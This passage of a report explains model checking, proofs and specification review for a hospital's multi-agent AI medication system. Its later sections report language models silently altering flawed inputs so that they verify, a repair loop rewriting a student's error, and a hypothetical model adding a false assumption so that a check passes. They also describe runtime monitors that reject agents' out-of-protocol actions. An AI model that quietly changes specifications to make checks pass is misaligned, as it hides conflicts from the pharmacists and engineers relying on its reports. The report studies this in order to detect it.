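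Symmetry is the least demanding way to reduce the number of states. If the orders are interchangeable, a state in which the first is with C and the second with H is equivalent to the reverse, and the checker needs to examine only one of them. This reduces 2.2 billion combinations to about 364 million. The reduction cannot exceed a factor of six, the number of ways to arrange three orders. If the hospital gives urgent orders priority, the orders are no longer interchangeable and the reduction is lost. Symmetry can also cause TLC, the model checker for TLA+, to miss liveness violations, so engineers use it there only for safety properties.

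Symbolic search handles whole sets of states at once. The formula "C is idle" describes 216 of the 1,296 states for one order, and the checker stores the formula instead of the list. It extends the formula for the states reachable so far to include those reachable in one more step, and repeats this until a step adds no new states. MCMAS works this way and stores its formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that merge repeated parts. These diagrams can represent very large numbers of states, but their size is hard to predict because it depends on how the variables are ordered. For some systems, every ordering gives a diagram too large to store.

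An abstraction removes detail from a model. For example, the engineers could model one order fully and reduce the others to three yes-or-no facts: whether some other order is using the record, the stock or the pharmacist. That leaves at most 1,296 × 2³ = 10,368 states. Because the smaller model is an over-approximation, it can raise false alarms, such as a run in which other orders occupy the pharmacist for ever. Some tools replay each counterexample in the detailed model and, if it cannot happen there, add back the detail that rules it out and search again.

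Bounds limit the search and leave everything beyond them unchecked. With at most two orders at once, the hospital has about 1.7 million combinations, but the check will miss any fault that needs three. Engineers can also limit the length of the runs, which suits solvers that look for a counterexample of up to *k* steps. Xia and colleagues found one deadlock that took 97 steps to reach, which a limit of 50 would have missed.

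When none of these is enough, the engineers can simulate random runs of the model and estimate a probability. To be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, they need

*N* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 18,445 runs, however many states the model has. The price is certainty. If a deadlock occurs in one run in a million, 18,445 runs have less than a 2% chance of including it. The engineers also have to give every open choice a probability, including choices they left open because they didn't know how the language model would decide.

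### TraceFix: drafting, checking and repairing a protocol

TraceFix, Xia and colleagues' tool from May 2026, uses a language model to design protocols from a plain-English description of the task and TLC to check them. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model.

The language model first writes a *topology*, a structured list of the agents, the shared resources and the channels between agents, including which labels each channel may carry. A program rejects the topology if, say, a channel leads to an agent that doesn't exist. The language model then writes the agents' PlusCal processes, and TLC checks four properties:

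- no two agents hold the same lock;
- the agents never reach a state in which none of them can act and work remains;
- no agent finishes while it still holds a lock;
- once every agent has finished, no message is left unread.

If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the counterexample and edits the PlusCal processes but not the topology. This repeats until TLC finds no violations.

The researchers wrote 48 tasks, one at each of three difficulty levels for 16 scenarios, including a shared kitchen, a medical consultation and a semiconductor plant. All 48 designs eventually passed, 30 of them (62.5%) at the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs. Designs for 14 of the 16 easy tasks passed at the first attempt, but only 4 of the 16 for hard tasks did. Designing and checking a protocol took about ten minutes on average and cost $4.33.

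The nine tasks that involved only locks all passed at the first attempt, because the language model took locks in a fixed order. The failures came from message passing. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks. In seven of these, an agent committed to waiting on one channel before finding out which channel would have a message. In six, a coordinating agent stopped too early.

#### A seven-agent deadlock

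One of the hard tasks shows how an agent can stop too early. Seven agents write a survey paper. Four researchers each cover a topic, a data analyst makes the figures, a reviewer judges the sections and an editor assembles the paper. The topology has six locks and 17 channels. TLC's 97-step counterexample to the first draft ends like this:

1. The analyst answers one data request from each researcher and stops, having done everything in its process.
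2. The reviewer asks the fourth researcher to revise.
3. The researcher sends its data to the analyst again and waits for new figures, which never come.
4. The reviewer waits for the revised section, and the editor waits for the reviewer's approval.

Each process looks reasonable on its own, and the fault appears only if a revision request arrives after the analyst has stopped. The language model rewrote the analyst to accept requests from any researcher in any order, and to stop only when every researcher has signalled that it is finished. The reviewer had a similar fault because it stopped after a fixed number of approvals. A second repair gave it the same kind of check. TLC then explored 7.7 million states and found no violation.

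The hospital's C would have this fault if it closed an order after its first report while H could still send the order back for a second check.

### How the checked protocols performed

Xia and colleagues then had language models carry out all 48 tasks in simulation, in four arrangements:

- Monitored: the agents get the checked protocol in their prompts, and a monitor rejects any message or lock request outside the topology.
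- Prompt only: they get the same prompts and tools, but nothing enforces the topology.
- Mediated: a central program carries out all locking and messaging for them.
- Chat only: they share a chat room, with no locks, channels or protocol.

With two language models, three levels of injected faults and three repetitions, this came to 3,456 runs. These are the results for the stronger language model, GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs in each row:

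| Arrangement | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met | Average completion | Tool calls that hit a resource in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 8.8% | 81.5% | 89.4% | 3.2% |
| Prompt only | 21.1% | 69.7% | 86.2% | 7.3% |
| Mediated | 4.5% | 44.7% | 78.4% | 1.9% |
| Chat only | 32.6% | 29.3% | 75.0% | 61.2% |

Mediation nearly halved the deadlock rate but left more than half the runs incomplete because the mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. A hospital that wants strict enforcement should therefore include branches in the protocol for tool failures, such as a jammed cabinet or a lost connection to the stock list.

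With the weaker GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and mediated arrangements, and by 30 to 36 in the other two. The monitor rejected 2,350 operations, up from 1,354. So enforcement seems to matter more when the agents are weaker, though both language models are well behind the best available at the end of 2026.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of model checking. The prompt-only agents also had instructions derived from the checked protocol, so the gap between the first two rows measures the effect of the monitor. The chat-only agents had no locks or channels.

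The smaller experiment, in which deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% of runs to 14.1%, isolates the effect of checking the protocol because all 270 runs, across 15 tasks, used the monitor. Average completion was 82.1% with the checked protocols and 72.6% without. The difference was largest when the researchers injected faults, since a fault leads to retries and unusual timings that a draft tends to overlook.

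One of the 15 tasks also shows why testing is a poor substitute for checking the design. In the failed version, a developer agent could hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, as another agent held the build server and waited for the repository. TLC found this circular wait, but none of the nine test runs deadlocked, and every run without injected faults met all its objectives. With two faults per run, average completion fell to 70.8%, compared with 100% for the repaired version.

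#### Why checked protocols still failed

A rate of 14.1% is high for designs that had passed an exhaustive search. One reason is that agents took steps out of order, and the monitor did not check the order. Xia and colleagues suggest having the monitor track each agent's place in its process.

The search did not cover liveness either. Xia and colleagues left it out because some endless loops are legitimate, such as when a reviewer keeps rejecting a paper. The hospital needs to check liveness because its completion requirement is a liveness property. It could check completion under the assumptions that H eventually decides every order and that P resubmits an order at most twice. Liveness checks would also catch a kind of deadlock that the second of the four properties does not cover. If P and D wait on each other while C keeps checking new orders forever, some agent can always act, so TLC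 reports no deadlock.

Bounds are a less likely cause. TLC allowed at most three waiting messages per channel. When the researchers raised the limit to five and then seven for the five hard tasks with the most channels, four passed every time. The fifth, a manufacturing task, ran out of time after 300 seconds at all three limits, which seems inconsistent with their statement that every check took less than 60 seconds. Their explanation is that some hard tasks finish in the time available only with a lower limit or a simpler model of retries.

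A simplified model passes its check partly because it describes an easier task. Five of the 29 repair attempts responded to a check that had timed out, and the easiest remedy is to remove branches and retries from the protocol. On one such task, the version that passed did no better than the version that failed. If a check of the hospital's design times out, the engineers should get a pharmacist's approval for anything they remove.

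### Proof for any number of orders

A bounded search that covers three orders does not check a fourth. A proof by induction covers any number of orders by showing that no step breaks an invariant, as in Event-B.

Take the approval requirement in the form

dispensed ∩ high_risk ⊆ approved

and a cabinet that opens for a high-risk order only if the order is in `approved`. Suppose D can dispense any order for which the cabinet is open. (Assume also that C marks orders before the cabinet opens, and leave withdrawals aside.) The design is correct, but the induction fails at D's step. The formula has no information about which orders the cabinet is open for, so it cannot rule out a state in which the cabinet is open for an unapproved order. That state is unreachable, but the proof has to establish this. The engineers need a second statement:

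open ∩ high_risk ⊆ approved

The cabinet's own rule preserves this statement, and together the two statements remain true after every step. A model checker doesn't need the added statement, because it never visits the unreachable state. In a proof, someone has to find the missing statement, and a real system may need hundreds. A failed proof is also less informative than a counterexample, because the requirement may be false or the proof may only be missing a statement.

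Engineers write these proofs in a *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Language models are therefore well suited to writing proofs, since the kernel rejects their mistakes.

#### What AI has changed

The effort needed for proof has fallen quickly. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes an early case in which Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker stops one part of a program from changing data that another part is relying on. The work took Sergey 27 working days with Claude's help, against an estimated five to six months without it. Claude handled the routine cases and repairs, and Sergey supplied the new ideas.

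By September 2026, Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). It worked largely autonomously and took 11 days to write the proof in 13 million lines of Lean.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) notes that verifying software used to take "years of expert effort". With the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to check for crashes. Claude proved that no input below a certain size could cause a crash, and it also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

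EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that cover 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB, for programs that run a single thread on a modelled RISC-V processor. The work took a few weeks. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no program could try them one at a time. A library proved not to crash can still return wrong answers.

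Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal, published in November, is closer to the hospital's problem because it concerns a protocol between parties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents proved security properties of `libsignal`, Signal's reference implementation, down to its machine code. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a key today cannot read earlier messages. Another is that a conversation becomes secure again after such a theft. Earlier proofs about widely used cryptographic protocols had not covered the unmodified code that people run.

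The paper reports about 6.5 million lines of proof, while the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million". A more useful number is 26,000, the count of lines of security definitions and processor description that the proofs assume are correct. Lean's kernel can't check whether those lines describe what Signal's users want, so people have to.

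The work took four weeks and covered two-person conversations but not key generation, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). To check the definitions, the researchers put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each violated a security theorem.

All of these software proofs concern code, in which every instruction has a defined effect, and not the behaviour of agents. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses the nearest case, in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. This led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions, but Claude was still analysing the software around the agents.

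The hospital could now reasonably aim to prove that the machine code of the cabinet lock and the approval screen meets the approval requirement. Most hospitals could not have done this a year earlier. No comparable proof is available for C's judgement, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a dangerous order that covers everything a patient's notes might contain.

### Choosing a method

Model checking is still useful even though proofs have become easier to produce. A design changes many times before anyone builds it, and at that stage the engineers need a counterexample within a minute. The choice of method depends mainly on the size of the model, whether the hospital needs numerical results, and whether it can accept bounds.

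| Situation | Method | Tools | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to tens of millions of states, and bounds are acceptable | Search state by state | TLC, SPIN | Anything beyond the bounds |
| Many more states, or questions about knowledge and ability | Symbolic search | MCMAS | Predictable memory use |
| Deadlines in real time | Search over groups of clock values | Uppaal | Some scale, since each clock adds to the search |
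| Probabilities, with a model small enough to search | Solving equations over the states | PRISM | Some scale, and it needs trustworthy input figures |
| Probabilities, with a model too large to search | Random simulation | PRISM, Uppaal | Certainty, and most rare events |
| No bound is acceptable | Theorem proving | Lean, Rocq, Event-B | Automatic counterexamples |

The hospital would need several of these methods. It could start by running TLC with two orders, which is enough to expose the race for the record and the deadlock over the stock list, and move to three orders once the design is stable. PRISM could then show how often dangerous orders get past C, and Uppaal could check whether H's 30-minute limit leaves enough time for a second pharmacist. The approval requirement is worth proving because it has to hold even on a day with forty orders.

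## Checking that the specification says what was meant

A proof that holds on a day with forty orders is still worthless if it proves the wrong formula. The engineers might define `approved` as "H has opened the order and closed it again" because an early prototype had no button for refusing. Lean's kernel would then accept every step of the proof, and D would dispense orders that H had just turned down. The hospital would be better off with no proof, since it would at least keep looking for the fault. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a proof checker can't establish that a formal model matches the real system, or that a specification matches what people want.

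Software can find some mismatches between a specification and what was meant without knowing what anyone wanted, because nobody could have meant certain specifications. Finding the rest requires someone who knows the work to look at examples.

### Consistency

A set of requirements is consistent if at least one trace satisfies all of them. The hospital might add a daily stock count to its rules for the medicine cabinet:

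| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| D opens the cabinet for a stock count before the day's first order | (¬ordered) U (open ∧ ¬ordered) |
| The cabinet is open only if H has approved an order | G(open → approved) |
| H can approve an order only once one has arrived | (¬approved) W ordered |

These requirements contradict each other only when all of them are taken together, so an engineer who compares them in pairs will find nothing wrong. The stock count requires the cabinet to be open before the first order, but the cabinet can be opened only with an approval, and an approval can be given only for an order. The hospital could exempt the stock count from the approval rule, but it would then have to keep D from taking medicine out during a count.

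An ordinary model checker can search for conflicts between requirements. The engineers build a model in which every proposition may change freely at every step, and ask the checker to prove that the requirements never all hold on one trace. A counterexample is a trace that satisfies all of them, which shows that they are compatible. If the checker finds none, the engineers remove requirements one at a time until they have a minimal group that still conflicts.

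Contradictory assumptions do more damage than contradictory requirements. If no trace satisfies the assumptions about H and the ward, every design passes every check that relies on them. People soon notice contradictory requirements because every design fails them.

### Realisability

Consistency takes only one lucky trace. Suppose the hospital wants D to dispense each high-risk order within five minutes, and still never without approval. With one step per minute, the formulas for one order are

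G(ordered → F[0,5] dispense)

(¬dispense) W approve

The requirements are consistent, because H may approve after two minutes, but they are not realisable, because H may also not answer. D must then either dispense without approval by the fifth minute or miss the deadline, however it is designed.

The remedy is an assumption about H. As in the game between H and D, it should be only that H *decides* in time, not that H approves, and the deadline has to allow for a refusal:

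| | Formula |
|---|---|
| Assumption | G(ordered → F[0,4](approve ∨ refuse)) |
| Deadline | G(ordered → F[0,5](dispense ∨ refuse)) |

Only the deadline should depend on this assumption, since the approval requirement has to hold even if H is late.

The system must also be unable to satisfy its specification by breaking an assumption. If the engineers assumed that no more than ten orders wait for H, the deadline would no longer apply once an eleventh was waiting. P controls how many orders it sends, so a design in which P sends H too many orders would count as correct. The limit of ten should therefore be a requirement on P.

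Reactive synthesis goes further and builds a controller from the formulas whenever one exists. *Towards Adaptive Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez-Barcenilla and Sánchez, 2024) reports that synthesis has been limited to propositions that are simply true or false. For requirements about quantities such as doses, the paper builds on a technique that translates the formulas into plain LTL formulas that are realisable exactly when the originals are.

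A controller built this way may be useless. For example, a synthesis tool given the hospital's original three requirements could return a controller that refuses every order. *Synthesizing Non Vacuous Systems* (2017) therefore adds to synthesis a check that hardware engineers had long used on finished designs.

### Vacuity

Suppose that, to save states, an engineer cuts C's verdicts in the model from three to two, "routine" and "blocked". The checker now reports that the approval requirement holds:

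G((high_risk ∧ dispense) → approved)

The property holds because the model never produces a high-risk order, and it would still hold if the cabinet had no lock.

A property that passes in this way is vacuous. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the definition that most early work used: a formula φ is vacuous in one of its parts ψ if replacing ψ with any other formula makes no difference to whether the model satisfies φ. Nobody has to try every replacement. If ψ appears only once, the engineers can substitute whichever of "true" and "false" makes φ hardest to satisfy. For `approved` that is "false":

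G((high_risk ∧ dispense) → false)

If this check also passes, the result does not depend on approval. In a model that works as intended, the check fails, and the counterexample is a run in which H approves a high-risk order and D dispenses it. That run is worth showing to a pharmacist anyway.

Vacuous passes are common. At IBM, Beer and colleagues found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the surroundings.

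Some vacuous results deserve more attention than others. For example, the completion requirement G(ordered → F settled), where `settled` means dispensed or refused, holds vacuously if the model satisfies either of two stronger formulas. One is G ¬ordered, which means that no order ever arrives, and the other is GF settled, which means that the system keeps settling orders forever. One way to rank them is by their probability on a random trace, where a coin toss decides whether each proposition is true at each step. G ¬ordered has probability 0 on such a trace, so it is alarming if the model satisfies it, while GF settled has probability 1 and is unsurprising.

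The engineers can look for vacuity before they have a model. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* builds on earlier work that removes formulas already implied by the rest of the specification. If the specification still contains a rule from an old draft that D never dispenses high-risk orders, G ¬(high_risk ∧ dispense), that rule makes the approval requirement redundant, and one of the two is presumably a mistake.

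Proofs have the same weakness. Tolmach and Klaus retell a case in which a language model had to formalise the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the premise was impossible and the false claim became provable.

Houdini, an older tool that does not use a language model, often produces specifications that pass a verifier but exclude every valid input. It specifies Java methods with preconditions, which the inputs must meet, and postconditions, which the result must meet. It starts from a large set of templates and deletes every candidate that a verifier refutes. A verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones remain. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) found that Houdini's output passed the verifier for 113 of 120 methods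 in one benchmark, the best result of any tool they tried. But across their two benchmarks, 90.7% of its accepted specifications with a postcondition had a precondition that excluded every valid input.

Vacuity checking is now a standard step in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but has no equivalent for the hand-written checks that engineers put around AI agents. The hospital might run a script every night to confirm that each high-risk order in the log has an approval. If C stopped marking orders as high-risk, the script would still pass. The script should at least report how many high-risk orders it examined and raise an alarm if there were none.

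### Coverage and mutation

A model can satisfy a requirement for the right reasons even though the specification as a whole leaves something out. Coverage checks look for parts of the system that "do not play a role in" verification, as the survey *Sanity checks in formal verification* puts it. The usual method is mutation, in which engineers make a small change to a correct model and check it again. If every requirement still holds, the specification doesn't constrain the part they changed.

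| Change to the hospital model | Requirement that fails |
|---|---|
| The cabinet opens before H decides | Approval |
| D loses one order in a hundred | Completion |
| The agents ignore the lock on the patient record | One writer |
| D gives the medicine to the wrong patient | None |
| C checks allergies before doses instead of after | None |

None of the hospital's three requirements mentions the patient, so they don't rule out the wrong patient, which is a serious gap. They also leave the order of C's checks open, but this is harmless, and a requirement about it would restrict the design for no benefit. A mutation tool reports both in the same way, so someone has to go through the list to identify the serious gaps.

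A specification's mutation score is the percentage of deliberately altered versions of the code, called mutants, that fail verification against it. A score of 100% is the wrong target. Misu and colleagues give the example of a short Java method that swaps upper and lower case, with 33 mutants. An exact specification scored 94%, because two of the mutants behave just like the original. An empty specification still scored 9%, because the verifier can fail on altered code for reasons unrelated to the specification.

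The engineers can also alter an expected result and check whether the specification rejects it, which requires no model or program. Suppose the rule for C's dose check is that a dose must be above zero and at most 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the right dose for a 20 kg child in one example is 300 mg. The rule correctly accepts 300 mg and rejects 3,000 mg, where someone has added a zero. But it also accepts 30 mg, where someone has dropped a zero, so it needs a higher minimum. Changing 300 to 301 would have revealed much less. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that the altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make, and tenfold errors are an obvious choice for doses.

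### Too weak and too strict

A specification is *too weak* if it accepts a trace that the hospital regards as wrong, and *too strict* if it rejects one that the hospital regards as right. The same rule can be both. For example, "D never dispenses an order that H has not approved" is too strict because it stops D from dispensing routine painkillers without H's approval. It is also too weak if an approval remains valid after the dose changes.

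Examples can test for each fault separately. A specification is too strict if it rejects a correct example and too weak if it accepts a wrong one. These faults need opposite repairs, so a single score can't show an engineer what to change. Misu and colleagues report a machine-written specification for the case-swapping method that had both faults, although a verifier accepted it. Its precondition was too strict because it ruled out characters such as "+", which the method correctly leaves alone. Its postcondition was too weak because it required only that each lowercase letter become some capital letter, not the matching one.

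Papers in this area use "sound" and "complete" inconsistently. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it does not reject correct behaviour and "complete" if it rejects incorrect behaviour. In program analysis the meanings are reversed, so a sound tool misses no errors and a complete one raises no false alarms. Some papers on specifications follow that usage, so "sound" may mean "not too strict" in one paper and "not too weak" in another. Misu and colleagues pair "complete" with "correct" instead of "sound". Readers need to check each paper's definitions before comparing figures.

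Scores based on examples are also only a rough guide to whether a specification is good enough. Two experienced Java programmers judged 100 specifications for Misu and colleagues without seeing any scores, and the automatic verdict matched theirs on 67.

### How well people read formulas

The simplest check would be to ask an expert whether the formulas are right. Researchers often justify formal specifications by saying that people can read them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim for temporal logic, none of which had tested it on anyone but their own authors.

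They then tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without going near the red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a map and a specification in signal temporal logic, written as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. Participants had to decide whether *every* plan that satisfied the specification would win. The possible answers were valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy the specification, and invalid because some plan that satisfied it would lose.

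Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would score 33%. Half of the cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, higher than the average participant.

Participants tended to err in a dangerous direction. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. A pharmacist could likewise picture H approving an order and D dispensing it, and conclude that the approval formula is fine.

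Participants who were more familiar with formal methods did only slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.28), and they were as confident when wrong as when right. Participants preferred the English version, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. Considering every trace that a rule allows seems to be harder than reading the symbols.

The game was new to everyone, and a wrong answer cost 67 cents. A pharmacist reviewing a rule about dispensing knows the work and has more at stake, but I would still not rely on a signature under a page of formulas to show that the formulas say what was meant.

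#### Writing is harder than reading

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) looked for the misunderstandings behind such mistakes in linear temporal logic. In their first round, 90 students wrote and answered questions, and the researchers used the most revealing ones in three later rounds. These were the error rates:

| Participants | LTL into English | English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
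| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

So even researchers got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong, and the questions were about three coloured lights.

The most common error in writing was to leave out an "always". For the rule that D never dispenses an order once H has refused it, this gives

G(refuse → ¬dispense) instead of G(refuse → G ¬dispense)

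If `refuse` is true only at the moment of refusal, the version on the left allows D to dispense one step later.

Another typical error treats "eventually" as though it picked out the first occasion. Asked to write that a light is on in exactly one state, several people, including experts, gave a formula of this form:

F(dispense ∧ X G ¬dispense)

As a rule that D dispenses an order exactly once, it fails badly. It is true of a run with three doses, because there is still a last dose with none after it. The correct formula is

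(¬dispense) U (dispense ∧ X G ¬dispense)

The faulty version is consistent and realisable, and it need not be vacuous. Greenman and colleagues note that a property can pass a vacuity check and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic. Mutation would expose the fault here, because the formula still holds after the engineers change D to dispense twice.

Half of the 57 students, and nine of the eleven who thought aloud, misread "*x* until *y*" as true even if *y* never happens. U and W in the approval requirement differ on this point, since only U requires *y* to happen eventually.

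#### Training and better displays

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether practice with examples would help. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications in a similar game, this time with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. A control group only gave answers. The others had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that obeyed it before answering "invalid". For some of them, software also checked that each path obeyed the specification.

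| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The experiment had only 16 to 18 people in each group and a single session, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one seems unlikely. Without feedback, 34% of the paths that people drew violated the specification they were meant to illustrate.

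One participant took a better approach than most and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. The hospital's reviewers could similarly ask how D might harm a patient while obeying every rule. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people trained to find loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers, may be better at this than experts in logic.

In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) later used the research on misunderstandings to build an automated tutor that adapts its exercises to each learner's errors. The nearest recent study of displays concerns requirements in ordinary language. In *Req-Space*, Parveen, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people interactive diagrams of how requirements relate to one another. Participants generally found the diagrams helpful, though some misread the relationships.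 All participants completed the study's two phases in the same order, so the effect of the diagrams can't be separated from that of practice.

### Asking the person who knows

In an article published in March 2026, Lahiri treats these difficulties as one problem, which he calls intent formalization. It consists of turning what a person informally wants into specifications that a computer can check. He argues that only the user can settle whether a specification is right. Engineers can test a program against its specification, but they cannot test the specification in a comparable way, because the intention exists only in someone's head.

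Expert review is not a substitute. One of his examples is a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. Automatic mutation of the outputs found the fault, and changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes it. The same mistake would be easy to make with C's report on clashes, because a blank report satisfies "Every clash in the report is a real clash".

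Because the user's time is limited, Lahiri wants to ask the questions whose answers are most informative. TiCoder, a tool he helped to develop, has a language model write several candidate programs from one request. It looks for inputs for which the candidates give different outputs, and shows the user one such input with a possible output. The user answers yes, no or "undefined", and the tool discards the candidates that don't fit the answer. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they correctly evaluated rose from 40% to 84%.

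The hospital could apply this to formulas. Suppose it is unclear whether an approval remains valid after a change of dose, the end of H's shift, or the patient's move to another ward. These three uncertainties give eight possible formulas. To compare two of them, φ and ψ, the engineers ask a model checker for a trace that satisfies φ but not ψ. They then describe the trace to a pharmacist as a story and ask whether it is acceptable. For example, H approves an order at two in the afternoon and goes home at eight, and D dispenses at nine. Three such questions, one for each uncertainty, reduce the eight formulas to one without the pharmacist having to read any of them.

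Traces that only just satisfy a specification are also worth showing. Hurley and colleagues propose generating them using the robustness values of signal temporal logic. For the medicine fridge, one might show a night at 7.9 °C when the limit is 8 °C. If the pharmacist would throw away medicine kept at that temperature, the limit is wrong.

Judging one story should be easier than judging every trace that a formula allows, but the evidence for this is limited. The TiCoder study used short benchmark functions, and a run with four participants and a dozen messages takes longer to follow. People's tendency to say yes to formulas could also carry over to stories. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people *which* of several specifications is valid, since they can't answer that question with a simple "yes", but nobody in these studies has tried this.

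"The user" is also a simplification, because a pharmacist, a ward doctor and a patient in pain may give different answers about an approval that lapses at eight o'clock. No formal check can resolve such a disagreement, but a concrete trace lets them see what they disagree about before D has to act. In the TiCoder study, the answers also stayed useful as permanent tests. The hospital can keep each trace with its verdict and rerun every trace whenever someone edits a formula.

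## How well language models write specifications

Few hospitals employ anyone who could write the formulas to be checked, and even researchers who had used temporal logic got 28% of their translations from English wrong. A language model is the obvious alternative. It usually produces formulas that a tool accepts, but how often they match the requirement's meaning varies widely between tests.

### The usual pipeline

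Most tools follow the same steps:

1. A language model reads the requirements and drafts a formal model, a set of properties, or both.
2. A parser checks the syntax.
3. A model checker or program verifier checks the draft.
4. If a check fails, the language model gets the error message or counterexample, revises the draft and submits it again.

TraceFix works this way, but its researchers fixed the four main properties in advance. *SpecMAS* (Agrawal, Ranade and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the properties too. The system starts from a standard operating procedure, the written instructions an organisation gives its staff. It picks out the variables and transitions and writes a model for NuSMV, a symbolic model checker. A reasoning agent extracts properties from the same procedure, including some that the text only implies. If NuSMV refutes a property, a debugging agent corrects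 the model, and the check repeats until every property holds. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrate the system on case studies and describe the result as "provable correctness by construction".

NuSMV proves that its model of the procedure satisfies the property, but both are machine readings of the procedure, and no step in the pipeline compares either with what the pharmacists wanted. Suppose the hospital's procedure requires a pharmacist to approve every high-risk order, and the language model assumes that an approval survives a change of dose. The NuSMV model then lets D dispense the changed order, the property allows it, and NuSMV finds nothing wrong. If the mistake were only in the property, the result could be worse, because the debugging agent might change a correct model to fit it.

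### Silent correction

A language model may also correct a mistake in its input without reporting it. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call it *silent correction* when a model turns an invalid input into a true formal statement. One of their examples is the earlier false claim about 3^*x* = 5. Kimina, a language model trained to formalise mathematics, made the claim provable by wrongly declaring *x* to be a natural number. Kimina was able to produce the right type, since it declared *x* to be a real number when given the correct version of the claim.

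To measure how faithfully systems translate mathematics into Lean, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as error-free and used GPT-5.2 to write a false version of each. Each system under test translated both versions into Lean, and an automated prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the translation of a false step can be proved, it is almost certainly unfaithful, so this method can detect errors without a reference answer.

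Cornish and colleagues published the results in August 2026. All four systems trained specially for formalisation often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of the four on correct steps, did so most often on the three harder sets of problems. The four general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen Plus, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, all did it less. The researchers think the specialised systems probably do this because they learn from statements with correct proofs. A hospital should therefore not assume that a specialised model is the safer choice.

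Repair loops can have the same effect. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged its translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%), but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In a typical case, a student had forgotten to transpose a matrix, so the dimensions no longer matched and Lean could not compile the statement. The loop corrected the student's error so that the statement would compile, although the language model was prompted to preserve the student's meaning.

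The hospital could have this problem with its five-minute deadline for high-risk orders, which is not realisable together with the approval requirement. A language model told to revise the formulas until they are realisable could add the assumption that H approves every order within four minutes. The check would then pass, and the pharmacists would not learn that their two rules conflict.

Models don't seem to game their formal statements as a general strategy for getting past the proof checker. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems and found no systematic gaming when a model wrote the formal statement and its proof together.

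A translation can also change the meaning of a correct input. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, found that 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level mathematics did this. Some left out a premise, and others swapped "for every" with "there is". In the hospital, a swap could turn "every high-risk order has a pharmacist who approves it" into "one pharmacist approves every high-risk order". Both sentences are grammatical and consistent, but the second would require the same pharmacist to be on duty at all times.

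### Rules for interacting agents

The closest test to the hospital's problem is genRTEC, from September 2026. With this method, Kouvaras and colleagues have language models write Event Calculus rules like those for H's overdue decisions. The prompts explain the rule language with a few examples, list the possible events, and then describe the protocol in English, one part at a time. The models get no feedback and no chance to repair their rules.

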